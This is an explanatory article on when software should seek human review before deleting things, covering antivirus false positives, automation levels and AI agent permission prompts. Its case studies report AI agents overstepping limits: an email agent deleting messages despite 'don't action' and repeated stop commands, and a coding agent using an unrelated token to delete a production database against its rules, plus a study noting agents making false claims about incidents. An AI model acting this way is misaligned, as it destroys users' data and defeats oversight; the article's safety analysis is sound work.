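# When software should ask before it deletes: human review of automated removals

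## How software comes to delete things on a person's behalf

Automated removal means deleting, disabling or taking down a file, program, record, post or account because software identified it for removal. Antivirus scanners remove infected files, and disk cleaners remove temporary ones. Package managers, which install and uninstall software on systems such as Linux, remove components that are no longer needed. Online platforms take down posts and close accounts. AI agents, which use a language model to run commands and operate other software, delete files while working on other tasks.

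Most of these removals are correct, and few users would want the software to ask about each one. But some are mistakes, and some of those can't be undone. Designers therefore have to decide when software should act alone and when it should wait for prior review, in which a person inspects a proposed removal before the software carries it out. The same question applies to other automated decisions that matter and are hard to reverse, but file deletion is the example that almost every computer user has encountered.

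### One scan in five steps

Suppose someone downloads a small utility, and Microsoft Defender Antivirus, the scanner built into Windows, flags it as malware (software written to do harm). The removal process has five steps: detect, propose, decide, execute, and restore.

During detection, the scanner reads the file and looks for signs of known or likely threats. A person can intervene at this stage by excluding a file from future scans, which Microsoft suggests to users whose harmless files Defender has quarantined. Quarantine moves a suspect file to a location where it cannot run but can still be restored.

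Defender then assigns each threat a level (low, medium, high or severe) and proposes a matching action, such as quarantine or removal. On a company's machines, an administrator can set the action for each level in advance, so the human judgement may be a setting chosen long before the utility arrives.

By default, Defender deals with threats automatically, though an administrator can set it to prompt the user. Sometimes it defers, meaning that it passes the decision to a person. Microsoft's *Protection History in the Windows Security App* describes an alert headed "Threat found - action needed", which lets the user quarantine the file or allow it on the device. Microsoft advises anyone who is unsure to choose quarantine.

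Defender acts in a moment, leaving the user little to do. How the user can restore a file depends on which action Defender took. If it quarantined a utility, the user can bring it back with the "Restore" command, but Defender will then detect it again and the user must allow it on the new alert. If Defender blocked and removed the file, "Allow" applies only to the next time the scanner detects it, so the user has to download the file again. This is a nuisance for a utility from a public website, and impossible for a file that existed only on that disk.

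Users also have limited time to restore a file. Defender keeps items in quarantine for 90 days by default, but its protection history drops the record of an event after two weeks, so a file can remain restorable for about eleven weeks after the notice of its removal has disappeared. Defender can also create a daily system restore point before it cleans anything, but this option is off by default.

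Other products involve the user after a file is quarantined but before it is deleted. The business scanners covered in Avast's *Resolving Threats* quarantine most threats automatically. The user then reviews them and either restores a file or confirms its deletion, which Avast describes as irreversible.

Disk cleaning shows the same variation within one operating system. Windows Central's *Why you should stop using Disk Cleanup on Windows 10* describes a cleanup in which the user ticks categories of files and then presses a button to remove them. It warns users to leave the Downloads category unticked because important files are often there. Storage Sense, according to Microsoft's *Storage settings in Windows*, can delete temporary files and the contents of the Recycle Bin automatically. It removes much the same files, but on a schedule instead of when the user decides.

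### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a harmless item that a scanner flags, and a false negative is a harmful item that it misses. When a program checks another program's actions, a false positive is a safe action that it blocks, and a false negative is a dangerous action that it allows.

A wrong removal is the deletion of something the owner wanted to keep. When a scanner makes one, the cause is a false positive. A disk cleaner can make one without misclassifying anything. For example, it might correctly detect that nobody has opened a file in the Downloads folder for two months and delete it, although the owner still wanted it. Better detection would not have prevented this, because only the owner knew the file was wanted.

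Reducing one kind of detection error usually increases the other, because detectors tend to score each item and flag those above a cut-off. In an invented example, a disk holds 100,000 files, ten of them malicious, and a scanner scores each file by its resemblance to malware. At a high cut-off, the scanner flags nine of the ten malicious files and one in a thousand harmless files, or about 100 false positives. If the vendor lowers the cut-off enough to catch the tenth malicious file, the scanner also flags every harmless file that scores at least as high. If that is one harmless file in 200, false positives rise to about 500. Even at the higher cut-off, harmless files outnumber malicious ones among the flagged items by about eleven to one, because the disk holds so many more of them. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires evidence that better separates malicious files from harmless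 ones.

Antivirus vendors have faced this trade-off for decades. *Spotlight on security*, an article by the testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, recounts that early scanners searched for exact definitions of known viruses and so raised few false alarms. Virus writers responded with polymorphic viruses, which disguise themselves by changing part of their code. Vendors then adopted looser methods, such as using one definition for a whole family of threats and monitoring how programs behave. These methods catch malware that no one has catalogued, but they also risk catching encryption programs and system-restore functions, which can hook into the operating system much as malware does.

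An antivirus product can reach a very high detection rate by blocking every program it has not seen before, but it then also blocks its users' less common software. For that reason, AV-Comparatives has included a false-positive test in its public tests since August 2008. Products raised an average of 22 false alarms each in those tests, usually on files with fewer than 100 current users, so people who run rare or newly written software face most of the risk. Frequent false alarms may also lead users to ignore warnings, including the true ones.

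### What deletion does to the data

The word "delete" covers several operations, and they leave the owner in very different positions.

On Linux, a program that deletes a file usually unlinks it. A file's name is a link to the stored data, and one file can have several names. According to the Linux man-pages' *unlink(2)*, unlinking deletes one name, and if that was the last name and no running program has the file open, the system deletes the file and makes its space available for reuse. Freeing the space does not itself wipe it, so recovery software can sometimes read the old contents until new data overwrites them. The owner of a wrongly removed file can't rely on this, because many solid-state drives erase freed space on their own. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Kissel, Scholl and colleagues, 2006) addresses leftover data for organisations that discard old drives and want nothing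 legible left on them.

A file moved to a recycle bin can still be restored, because the system keeps its contents and records where it came from, until a person or program empties the bin. Storage Sense can remove this protection automatically by deleting files from the bin once they reach a set age. Windows Central's *How to free up space automatically with Storage Sense on Windows 11* lists the options as 1, 14, 30 or 60 days, or never. Files deleted from a command line commonly skip the bin.

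Overwriting puts new data where the old data was. The US standards institute NIST has three methods for sanitizing storage, the mildest of which is called "Clear". Blancco, a company that sells erasure software, describes Clear as overwriting techniques that protect against simple recovery attempts through the ordinary user interface. A program can also overwrite a file by accident if it saves new contents under an existing file's name. This loss is easier to miss than a deletion because the name stays in the folder.

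A cloud volume is a virtual disk that a customer rents in a provider's data centre. A program can delete one with a single request to the provider, which may erase a whole database. The customer has no physical drive to search for remnants, so recovery depends on a snapshot (a copy of the volume from an earlier time), a backup kept elsewhere, or any grace period the provider allows. If the same credentials control the volume and its snapshots, a program with those credentials may be able to delete both.

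### AI agents and permission prompts

A scanner can do only a few things to a file, but an AI agent can do nearly anything its user can. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, describes how such agents work. A language model takes in and produces text, so it cannot access a disk by itself. A second program, the harness, gives it tools. To use one, the model emits a tool call, which is a structured request to read a file, for example, or run a command. The harness executes the call with the user's privileges and returns the result to the model, which issues the next call. One session may include hundreds of these rounds.

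A permission prompt is a request, shown while software is working, for the user to allow or refuse one action. With an agent, it appears after the model makes a tool call and before the call is executed. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test, and the model issues a command to delete a folder of old build files that appears to be in the way. The harness checks the command against its rules and then allows it, denies it, or prompts the user. The user sees nothing before the folder is deleted unless the rules require a prompt.

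Zhong and colleagues compared the rules in six products for programmers and found three places a prompt can come from. The first is a policy on built-in tools, which are operations the harness itself implements, such as reading and writing files. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot ask before a built-in tool writes to a file inside the project folder, while Codex CLI, OpenCode and Cursor let it write without asking.

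Prompts also come from filters on shell commands. The shell is the command line, through which an agent can run any program. A filter compares the text of each command with a list of patterns. Claude Code ships with about 150 of these patterns and OpenCode with 10, while Cursor has none by default. The remaining source of prompts is the sandbox, an environment that limits which files a command can reach. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the harness may ask the user for permission to run it again outside.

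A prompt of this kind shows the user a command, which may reveal little about its effects. In one example from the study, the prompt displays only a routine instruction to build a project, but the build also runs a script hidden in a malicious component. The script reads the user's SSH key (a credential for logging in to other machines) and changes the user's shell configuration. Filters have the same weakness, since a rule that blocks the standard delete command, "rm", doesn't stop a line of Python that deletes the same file.

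### Levels and functions of automation

Engineers had a vocabulary for dividing work between people and computers long before any of this software existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, proposed a scale of ten levels. In the form that became standard after 2000, it runs as follows:

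1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
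10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

Up to level 5, the person reviews a deletion before it happens. Level 6 offers a weaker form of review, because the software goes ahead unless the person objects. From level 7 on, the person can only react after the deletion.

A single number cannot fully describe a system that does one part of a job alone and leaves another part to its user. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and acting. Each can have its own level. The table places four familiar kinds of software on both scales, and the level given is for the removal itself.

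| | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Choosing | Acting | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus scanner (Defender's defaults) | Scanner reads files | Scanner looks for signs of a threat | Scanner picks the action for the threat level | Scanner quarantines or removes | 7; about 5 when it asks |
| Email spam filter | Filter reads incoming mail | Filter scores each message | Filter applies a cut-off | Filter moves the message to a junk folder | 8 |
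| Package manager | Program lists installed packages | Program works out which packages depend on which | User names a package; program adds those that must go with it | Program removes the list after a "yes" | 5 |
| AI agent | Model requests files and command output | Model interprets them | Model composes a command | Harness runs it, with or without a prompt | 5 or 7, changing from command to command |

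The spam filter is rated 8 because it usually sends no notice about individual messages, so the user finds out by opening the junk folder. A package manager moves from 5 to 7 when someone runs it with an option that answers "yes" in advance. A 7 is generous for the agent, because the harness displays each command's result, but that result may not mention every file the command changed.

A permission prompt involves the user only in the fourth function, when the command is about to run. By then the model has gathered the information, interpreted it and chosen the command, and the user often hasn't seen what went into those steps.

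The ten levels have critics, and Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken them more seriously than expected. In a 2020 preprint available from STS Roundtable, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objected that a one-dimensional scale can represent only cases in which more automation means less human control. File removal supports his objection. A scanner that quarantines a file and a scanner that destroys it are both at level 7 if they report what they did, but only the first leaves its user in control, for 90 days.

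### Five answers

Proposals for dealing with wrong removals fall into five kinds, which designers can combine. The most direct is to show the user a list of everything the software would remove and wait for approval. Another is to let the software act at once but give the person affected a stated time in which to restore the earlier state in full. A third is to ask only when the risk justifies it, so that the software handles routine removals alone and refers doubtful or high-stakes ones to a person. A fourth is to have a separate automated reviewer, usually a language model, allow or block an agent's actions in place of the user. The last is to hold a person responsible for the removal, whether a human or a program made the decision.

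## Cases in which software removed the wrong thing

Software has removed the wrong thing when there was no prior review, when the user went through a review without understanding it, and when the user required a review but never got one. The five cases here, from 2010 to 2026, differ in what a person could have seen beforehand and how much the owner could restore afterwards.

### McAfee and a core Windows file, April 2010

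On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released version 5958 of its virus definitions, the data its scanner uses to recognise malware. With these definitions, the scanner wrongly reported svchost.exe, a part of Windows, as a virus called W32/Wecorl.a on computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3.

A McAfee spokesman told eWeek that the update was meant for a new threat that attacks critical Windows system files. Svchost.exe is an obvious place to look for such a threat, because many legitimate programs run through it and, as a security analyst told Krebs on Security (2010), malware often injects itself into it. But the update also acted on healthy system files.

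McAfee's scanner quarantined, without asking first, a file that Windows needs to run properly. Some machines restarted over and over, and others lost their network connection. According to eWeek, the Kentucky state police reported problems, and several hospital emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away patients who didn't have traumatic injuries. McAfee said the fault affected "one half of one percent" of its users. Silicon UK's *McAfee Cockup* questioned that figure because a third of the staff in one office that used only Windows XP had lost a morning's work. A single office is poor evidence about the worldwide total, though.

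Asking users first would probably have changed little. The alert named a virus and a file in a Windows system folder, svchost.exe, and few people know what that file does. Microsoft now advises Defender users to choose quarantine when unsure, but users who did that here would have disabled their computers themselves. McAfee's testers were much better placed to notice the fault, since it appeared on an ordinary version of Windows. A McAfee spokesman said at first that the update had passed quality testing. Days later, IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* reported that the company blamed a change in its quality-assurance environment.

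Quarantine preserved the file. Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* explained that users could install a corrective definition and then restore svchost.exe from quarantine, but this required a computer that would stay on. Companies also had a central tool for distributing definitions. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* reported that this tool had apparently spread the faulty update faster and could not deliver the correction, because the affected machines had lost their network connection. McAfee published a separate repair tool, with a warning, reproduced in ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix*, not to restart an affected computer before using it. McAfee's main support forum went down under the traffic the same day. Even when software keeps a copy of what it removes, the owner can be unable to restore it if the restore command depends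 on the removed item.

McAfee promised changes mainly to its own release process. 404 Tech Support (2010) listed three levels of testing before McAfee released any definitions, and a whitelist of critical system files that the scanner would leave alone. AV-Comparatives describes such failures as rare but recurring across vendors. In one of its examples, an antivirus program identified its own update feature as malicious and could no longer update itself.

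### Steam and the missing desktop, 2021

In 2021, Linus Sebastian, who presents the YouTube channel Linus Tech Tips, set out to play games on Linux. He installed Pop!_OS, a version of Linux made by System76, and tried to add the games platform Steam through the system's graphical software store, but the installation failed. According to Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened*, he then typed the installation command into a terminal, which started APT, the package manager that the store uses.

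APT looks for a set of packages that can work together. Steam needed the 32-bit version of a package, but nobody had published the Pop!_OS build of it. APT could install Steam only by replacing the package with an older version from Ubuntu, the Linux system on which Pop!_OS is based. That version conflicted with Pop!_OS's own packages, including the desktop, so APT listed those for removal. GamingOnLinux (2021) quotes this explanation from a System76 engineer. APT had worked correctly, but its catalogue was faulty and did not record that a person installing a game would want to keep the desktop.

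Unlike McAfee's scanner, APT asked for confirmation before removing anything. It displayed the packages, warned the user that he was about to do something "potentially harmful", and required him to type "Yes, do as I say!" to continue. He typed the phrase, APT removed the desktop, and he had to reinstall the operating system.

All the information was on the screen, including a line stating that the operation would free 195 MB of disk space, an odd result for an installation. But Sebastian was new to Linux and had no reason to recognise the names of the packages that made up his desktop. Virtual Curiosities suggests that he may have taken the strange phrase for a normal part of using Linux. He also wanted Steam, and the terminal offered him no way to continue except typing the phrase. Some Linux users blamed him for ignoring a clear warning. The warning was accurate, but it was useful mainly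 to someone who already knew what an essential package was. Experiments on reviewers' attention are needed to establish how often people override such warnings, since a single case can't show this.

Both groups of developers responded by taking the choice away from most users. System76 changed its copy of APT so that the prompt would not appear unless the user had first created a special file. APT's own maintainers released version 2.3.12 on 17 November 2021. In that version, APT no longer removes essential packages to resolve a conflict, and a user who wants to remove one must add an explicit option to the command (Launchpad, *apt 2.3.12 source package in Debian*, 2021). Klode, the developer who proposed the option in *Require argument to remove essential packages, do not prompt* (2021), gave the reason as "Let's make this one step harder." According to GamingOnLinux's *APT 2.3.12 package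 manager released, will no longer let you break everything* (2021), the new error message doesn't explain how to override the refusal, so that people won't just copy the instruction from it.

Sebastian lost little, because he had installed the system about 15 minutes earlier and could download everything again. He would have lost far more if he had needed to fully reinstall a computer with years of settings and local files.

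### OpenClaw and the inbox, February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an AI agent that she ran on a Mac mini and messaged from her phone, to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to". The method had worked well on a small test inbox.

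Her real inbox was much larger, and its size triggered compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a session outgrows that limit, the harness replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a shorter version. By Yue's account, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, compaction lost her original instruction. The agent continued clearing the inbox without the condition she had attached.

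The OpenClaw agent then issued commands to move to the trash every message older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. A screenshot shows that at 6:00 p.m. Summer Yue asked the agent what it was doing, and that she told it to stop three times over the next three minutes. The commands continued, so she ran to the Mac mini to halt them. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) put the number of deleted messages at more than 200.

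Yue had asked for level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, in which the computer acts only after a person approves. She got something closer to level 7. Her requirement for prior review was only a sentence in the model's input. If OpenClaw's harness had held every delete command until she approved it, compaction could have shortened the conversation without affecting the rule. The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so it could not have exposed this weakness.

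She also noticed the mistake almost at once, but her messages from the phone failed to interrupt the commands. In most accounts of human oversight, noticing a mistake that quickly would count as success.

Some or all of the mail may have been recoverable. The visible commands refer to the trash. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* names Gmail as the service involved, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days. It is unclear from the published accounts whether Yue got the messages back.

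### PocketOS and its database, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings and customers. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had an AI agent working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a cloud volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

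To delete a storage volume, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that authorises a program to make requests to a service. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent found one in an unrelated file, where PocketOS had stored it for adding and removing web domains. The token also authorised the deletion of volumes. In nine seconds, one request deleted the database that PocketOS's customers were using.

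When Crane asked for an explanation, the model generated a reply stating that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This fits the sequence of commands but is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can generate a plausible but inaccurate account of its behaviour. The reply also quoted a standing rule against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane says the rule matched both Cursor's built-in instructions and his own project's rules, and neither stopped the deletion request.

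Railway's systems didn't stop the deletion either. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a volume from the web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used the API, which had no such window, so the volume was deleted immediately.

No person could have intervened within nine seconds. The better opportunity came when PocketOS created the token, but the two companies disagree about whether its access could have been limited. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments, and that nothing warned him how much access this one gave. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Even by Railway's account, a customer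 who took the easiest route got a token with more authority than the task needed.

The accounts of what PocketOS recovered conflict more sharply. Crane published his about 30 hours after the deletion. He wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume, so the deletion removed them too, and that his newest usable copy was three months old. That Saturday, people were arriving to collect cars, but the rental companies had no bookings for them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

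Abdelwahab later wrote that Railway recovered the database and that PocketOS has all its data again. In his account, the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard, but Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure. Railway confirmed the restoration to Live Science (*'I violated every principle I was given'*), and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that it took two days. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, still records "significant data loss", but a language model wrote it.

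The accounts conflict mostly because Crane was describing the situation before the recovery. PocketOS probably lost access to recent data for about two days rather than permanently. The main source for the claim that every record was recovered is Railway, which had a reputation to protect.

Customers also could not count on this kind of recovery. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer reported in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that they had deleted the wrong one of two volumes with the same API request, and asked whether any copy survived. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard. A removal is not reversible for the customer if it depends on a backup that the provider may or may not retrieve. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window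 to deletions through the API.

### 48,218 files behind Windows junctions, September 2026

The evidence for the last case is much weaker. It comes from a developer's Reddit post, since taken down, which TechRadar covered in two articles. One of them, *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, calls the deletion "alleged" in its headline and quotes an archived copy of the post. No independent examination of the computer has confirmed the story.

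According to the post, the developer had asked Claude Code to make eleven repairs to software for analysing stock-options data, working on copies and leaving the original files alone. Ten repairs went smoothly. The eleventh was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing, and the old mirror contained 614 junctions.

A junction is a Windows folder that redirects to another location. A program that opens it sees the files at that location as if they were inside the folder. Deleting the junction removes only the redirection, but a program that opens it and deletes the files it sees removes the real files. In this project, the junctions led to the developer's working files.

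The project's own script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a cleanup script. That script's safeguard for junctions covered only those at the top level, so it followed deeper ones and deleted what it found. In 103 seconds it removed 55,550 files, 48,218 of them from the live project. TechRadar gave conflicting accounts of the remaining 7,332 in two articles, describing them in one as files the job was supposed to delete and in the other as files copied from the old mirror.

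A permission prompt showing only the command to run the script would have given the developer little reason to refuse. Reading the script might have helped a person who knew about junctions and thought to check the deeper folders. A trial run that listed each file's real location would have been far easier to judge, because the number of files alone was more than seven times the roughly 7,300 deletions that were intended, according to one account.

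The developer relied on Git, which records successive versions of files, to recover lost work. But Git keeps its history in a folder inside the project, and the script deleted most of that folder too. An index survived, so Git could list the names of thousands of files but not restore their contents. The developer admitted to not using GitHub properly, and he had no copy of the history on another machine. Afterwards the agent promptly displayed a message telling him to stop and read because it had broken something. The message was accurate, but he apparently had no way to reverse the loss.

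### What 290 public reports add

These five cases were chosen because they are well known, so they may all be unusual. Zhong and colleagues give a broader picture of AI agents by analysing 290 public reports. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, before the PocketOS and junction cases. Of these, 205 were issues filed on GitHub, where programmers report software faults. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

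The researchers sorted the 290 reports into three groups. In 158, an agent had done confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a flaw without a demonstrated effect. To label impacts and causes, the researchers first analysed 100 reports by hand and defined their categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290. The researchers compared its labels with their own for the first 100, reviewed the rest, and refined the definitions as they went.

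Among the 207 reports of harm or demonstrated attacks, deletion accounted for 39%, overwriting for 44%, and leaks of secrets such as passwords for 17%. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the folder the agent was working in. Each percentage excludes reports in which the relevant fact was unknown.

Among the reports in which recovery was known, 40% involved a loss that the user could not fully reverse. The loss was total in 23% and partial in 17%, where it included work the user had not yet saved to Git. Another 29% took substantial effort to recover from, and 31% were easy to recover from. In 68% of the reports that recorded an agent's reaction, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it made false claims about what had happened.

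The study's analysis of causes covers all 290 reports and assigns each to one or more of three roles, with an average of about 1.7 roles per report.

| Role | Reports | Most common problems |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 (58%) | Wrong action (130); instructions not followed (56); hidden instructions from an attacker (21) |
| Harness | 218 (75%) | Guardrails that failed (147); rules too rigid for the task (130) |
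| User | 105 (36%) | Automatic approval of everything (80); prompts that did not reveal the effect (31) |

The model's wrong actions ranged from misunderstanding the task to making small mistakes in a command. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of a project's code. Another tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, which is what "~" means on the command line. Yue's case matches a category that the study calls evicted instructions, in which compaction drops the user's instruction from the model's input. The researchers found this in 28 reports and note that a better model alone would not solve the problem, because the instruction would still be missing from its input.

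Rigid rules can cause harm indirectly. One user turned off Cursor's deletion protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Similarly, many of the 80 users in the study who had approved everything in advance did so to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session, so the study's user category covers poorly designed prompts as well as carelessness.

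The table may overstate the harness's lead. The causes include the 83 reports of flaws without demonstrated effects, and people who find a gap in a product's protections or file an issue with its maker are likely to report a fault in the harness. The researchers also built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, so they had reason to look closely at what existing harnesses fail to control. The overlap between roles is a more reliable finding, and the five cases fit it. At PocketOS, for example, the agent issued a request that its rules forbade, the token authorised it, and the API carried it out without a delay.

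These percentages are not failure rates, because nobody counted the total number of agent sessions or delete commands. Claude Code appears in 97 of the reports and Copilot in 28, but these counts can't show which is safer, since the products differ in how many people use them, how much those people delegate, and whether they report faults publicly.

The existing reports are also a skewed sample. A user who recovers a file in a minute has little reason to write about it, so the 40% probably overstates how often losses are permanent. Unnoticed losses bias other figures in the opposite direction. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports where this was known, but people who never notice a missing file don't report it. The reports show that certain failures happen and how their causes combine, but they can't be used to estimate how likely the next session is to delete something.

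### The five cases against four safeguards

The table shows which of four safeguards might have helped in each case: prior review, restorability, narrower permissions, and an automated reviewer. For McAfee and APT, "automated reviewer" means any second program that checks a proposed removal. The judgements about what would have helped are estimates, since nobody has rerun the events with the safeguards in place, and those for the junction case depend on the deleted post.

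| Case | Prior review | Restorability | Narrower permissions | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee, 2010 | Absent; most users would probably have approved | Present and failed: quarantine kept the file, but the computer could not run normally without it | Absent; barring the scanner from core Windows files would have helped | Absent; comparing the file with Microsoft's original would have helped |
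| Pop!_OS, 2021 | Present and failed: the user typed the phrase | Absent; a snapshot of the system would have helped | Absent; the refusal that APT added later would have helped | Absent; a check for installations that remove the desktop would have helped |
| OpenClaw, 2026 | Present and failed: it existed only as an instruction, which compaction lost | Unclear: the messages went to the trash, and their recovery is unreported | Absent; access to read mail but not delete it would have helped | None reported; would have helped if it kept its own copy of the instruction |
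| PocketOS, 2026 | Present and failed as a written rule; absent from the API, where a confirmation by a person would have helped | Present and failed at first: the volume's backups were unavailable, and recovery took two days | Absent; a token limited to web domains would have helped | Unclear whether Cursor's advertised guard was running; blocking the request would have helped |
| Junctions, 2026 (as alleged) | None reported; a list of real file locations would have helped | Present and failed: the script deleted Git's local history; a copy elsewhere would have helped | Absent; making the live files read-only would have helped | None reported; would have helped only if it traced the deeper junctions |

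## The case for showing the user the list first

Showing the user a list before deleting anything leaves the decision with the person who knows what each item is worth. A disk cleaner can read a file's size, its age and when it was last opened. These may be identical for a forgotten download and an old recording of the owner's grandmother, and only the owner can tell which one matters.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, apply the same argument to AI agents. One of their examples is an instruction to delete every ".tmp" file from a project folder. A program can easily find these files, but whether deleting them is safe depends on how the user has arranged the project and how they work. Users often leave such facts out of their requests, and Wang and colleagues argue that no model, however capable, can supply information nobody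 gave it. They cite an experiment in which letting agents ask clarifying questions raised their task success by up to 74%. That experiment dealt with incomplete instructions in general, so it is better evidence for consulting the user than for any particular way of doing so.

People usually recognise something they value when they see it, even if they had forgotten it, and a list gives them that chance. Nobody with 40,000 photos remembers them all. An agent with access to the owner's email might also infer that a recording matters. The argument for showing a list is weak for files that nobody made or chose, such as the images a browser stores so that pages load faster. Those are worth about the same to everyone, so the browser's developers can judge their value as well as the user can.

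Deleting a file by mistake can also do more harm than keeping one by mistake, because the deleted file may represent years of work, while an unneeded file usually just takes up disk space until the owner notices it. If the software keeps a doubtful file, the owner can still delete it later.

Active malware is the exception, because it can do more damage while the software waits for an answer. Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. At a hypothetical 50 files a second, it would encrypt 6,000 files during a two-minute wait. But the urgent step is to stop the program from running, and a scanner can often do that without deleting anything. An infected installer that sits unopened in the Downloads folder does no damage, so the scanner can wait for the user to review the list before removing it.

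### How half of an accurate scanner's list can be wrong

Suppose a scanner checks 200,000 files, 20 of them malicious. It detects 95% of malicious files and wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless ones. It would flag 19 of the malicious files and about 20 of the 199,980 harmless ones, so about half the files on its list are harmless, even though it rarely flags a harmless file.

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless files that the scanner flags. Someone looking at the list needs a different figure, the share of flagged files that are harmless. If *p* is the proportion of all files that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, that share is

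*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*].

In the example, *p* and *f* are both 0.0001 and *d* is 0.95, which gives about 51%. This percentage depends heavily on *p*. The table shows how it changes for the same scanner on disks with different amounts of malware.

| Malicious files among 200,000 | Malicious files flagged | Harmless files flagged | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | about 20 | 10% |
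| 20 | 19 | about 20 | 51% |
| 2 | about 2 | about 20 | 91% |
| 0 | 0 | about 20 | 100% |

Careful users rarely pick up malware, so their lists of flagged files are the least reliable. The scanner still reduces 200,000 files to a few dozen, which a person could go through.

A false-alarm rate of 0.01% is stricter than at least one certification requires. Version 1.4 of Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Methodology*, which sets the rules for a test of antivirus products, fails a scanner if it flags more than 0.05% of clean files or detects less than 75% of malicious ones. A product at both limits would flag 15 malicious files and about 100 harmless ones on the disk in the example. Most home users see far fewer false alarms, because scanners make most of their mistakes on rare files and home computers mostly hold common ones.

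Antivirus products also differ widely in how many false alarms they raise. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) reports 2 for Kaspersky, 3 for Microsoft and 54 for Panda in a March 2026 test of 20 products. Ten products have nine or fewer. Another nine have more than ten, the most that AV-Comparatives tolerates before lowering a product's score. The testers count several false alarms on one application as one, so the number of affected files can be higher. All the results come from one collection of clean files, so they are useful for comparing products but not for estimating the error rate on a particular person's disk.

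Antivirus testers disagree about whether all false alarms should count equally. AV-Comparatives considers the misclassification itself more important than which file was affected, partly because the detection rule that flagged an obscure program may later flag a common one. *Guidelines to False Positive* (2018), from the antivirus-testing standards body AMTSO, instead recommends grading false alarms by how critical they are. Counting them equally makes sense for judging a detector, but someone deciding what to delete cares more about the damage. No general grading can account for a file that is critical only to its owner.

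The labels that products attach to files give the owner little idea of what the scanner found. In the March 2026 test, Trend Micro's product labelled all eight of its false alarms "Threat", and Panda's labelled 52 of its 54 "Suspicious".

Whether some programs should be removed depends on what the user wants. Scanners use "potentially unwanted program" for software that isn't plainly malicious but that many people would rather not have, such as a toolbar bundled with a free video player. A remote-control program can also fall into this category. A company's help desk may install it to repair staff computers, and a fraudster may persuade a victim to install the same file. Analyzing the file alone can't distinguish these cases, but the user may know who installed it and why.

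Vendors sometimes make such judgements without telling the user. According to AV-Comparatives, some have defended false alarms by arguing that a program's licence agreement lacked a disclosure, or that the program was available only in Chinese or could not be closed from the system tray. AV-Comparatives rejects these as grounds for calling a file malware. It suggests that antivirus products explain each detection clearly and let users filter programs by language or by whether their licence is valid. Users could then decide for themselves whether these things matter.

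### Forms a review can take

Before deleting anything, several kinds of software collect the proposed removals so that the user can judge them together, instead of prompting for every file. Wang and colleagues note that asking an agent to reorganise a program's login code can lead to dozens of prompts, one for each file write or command.

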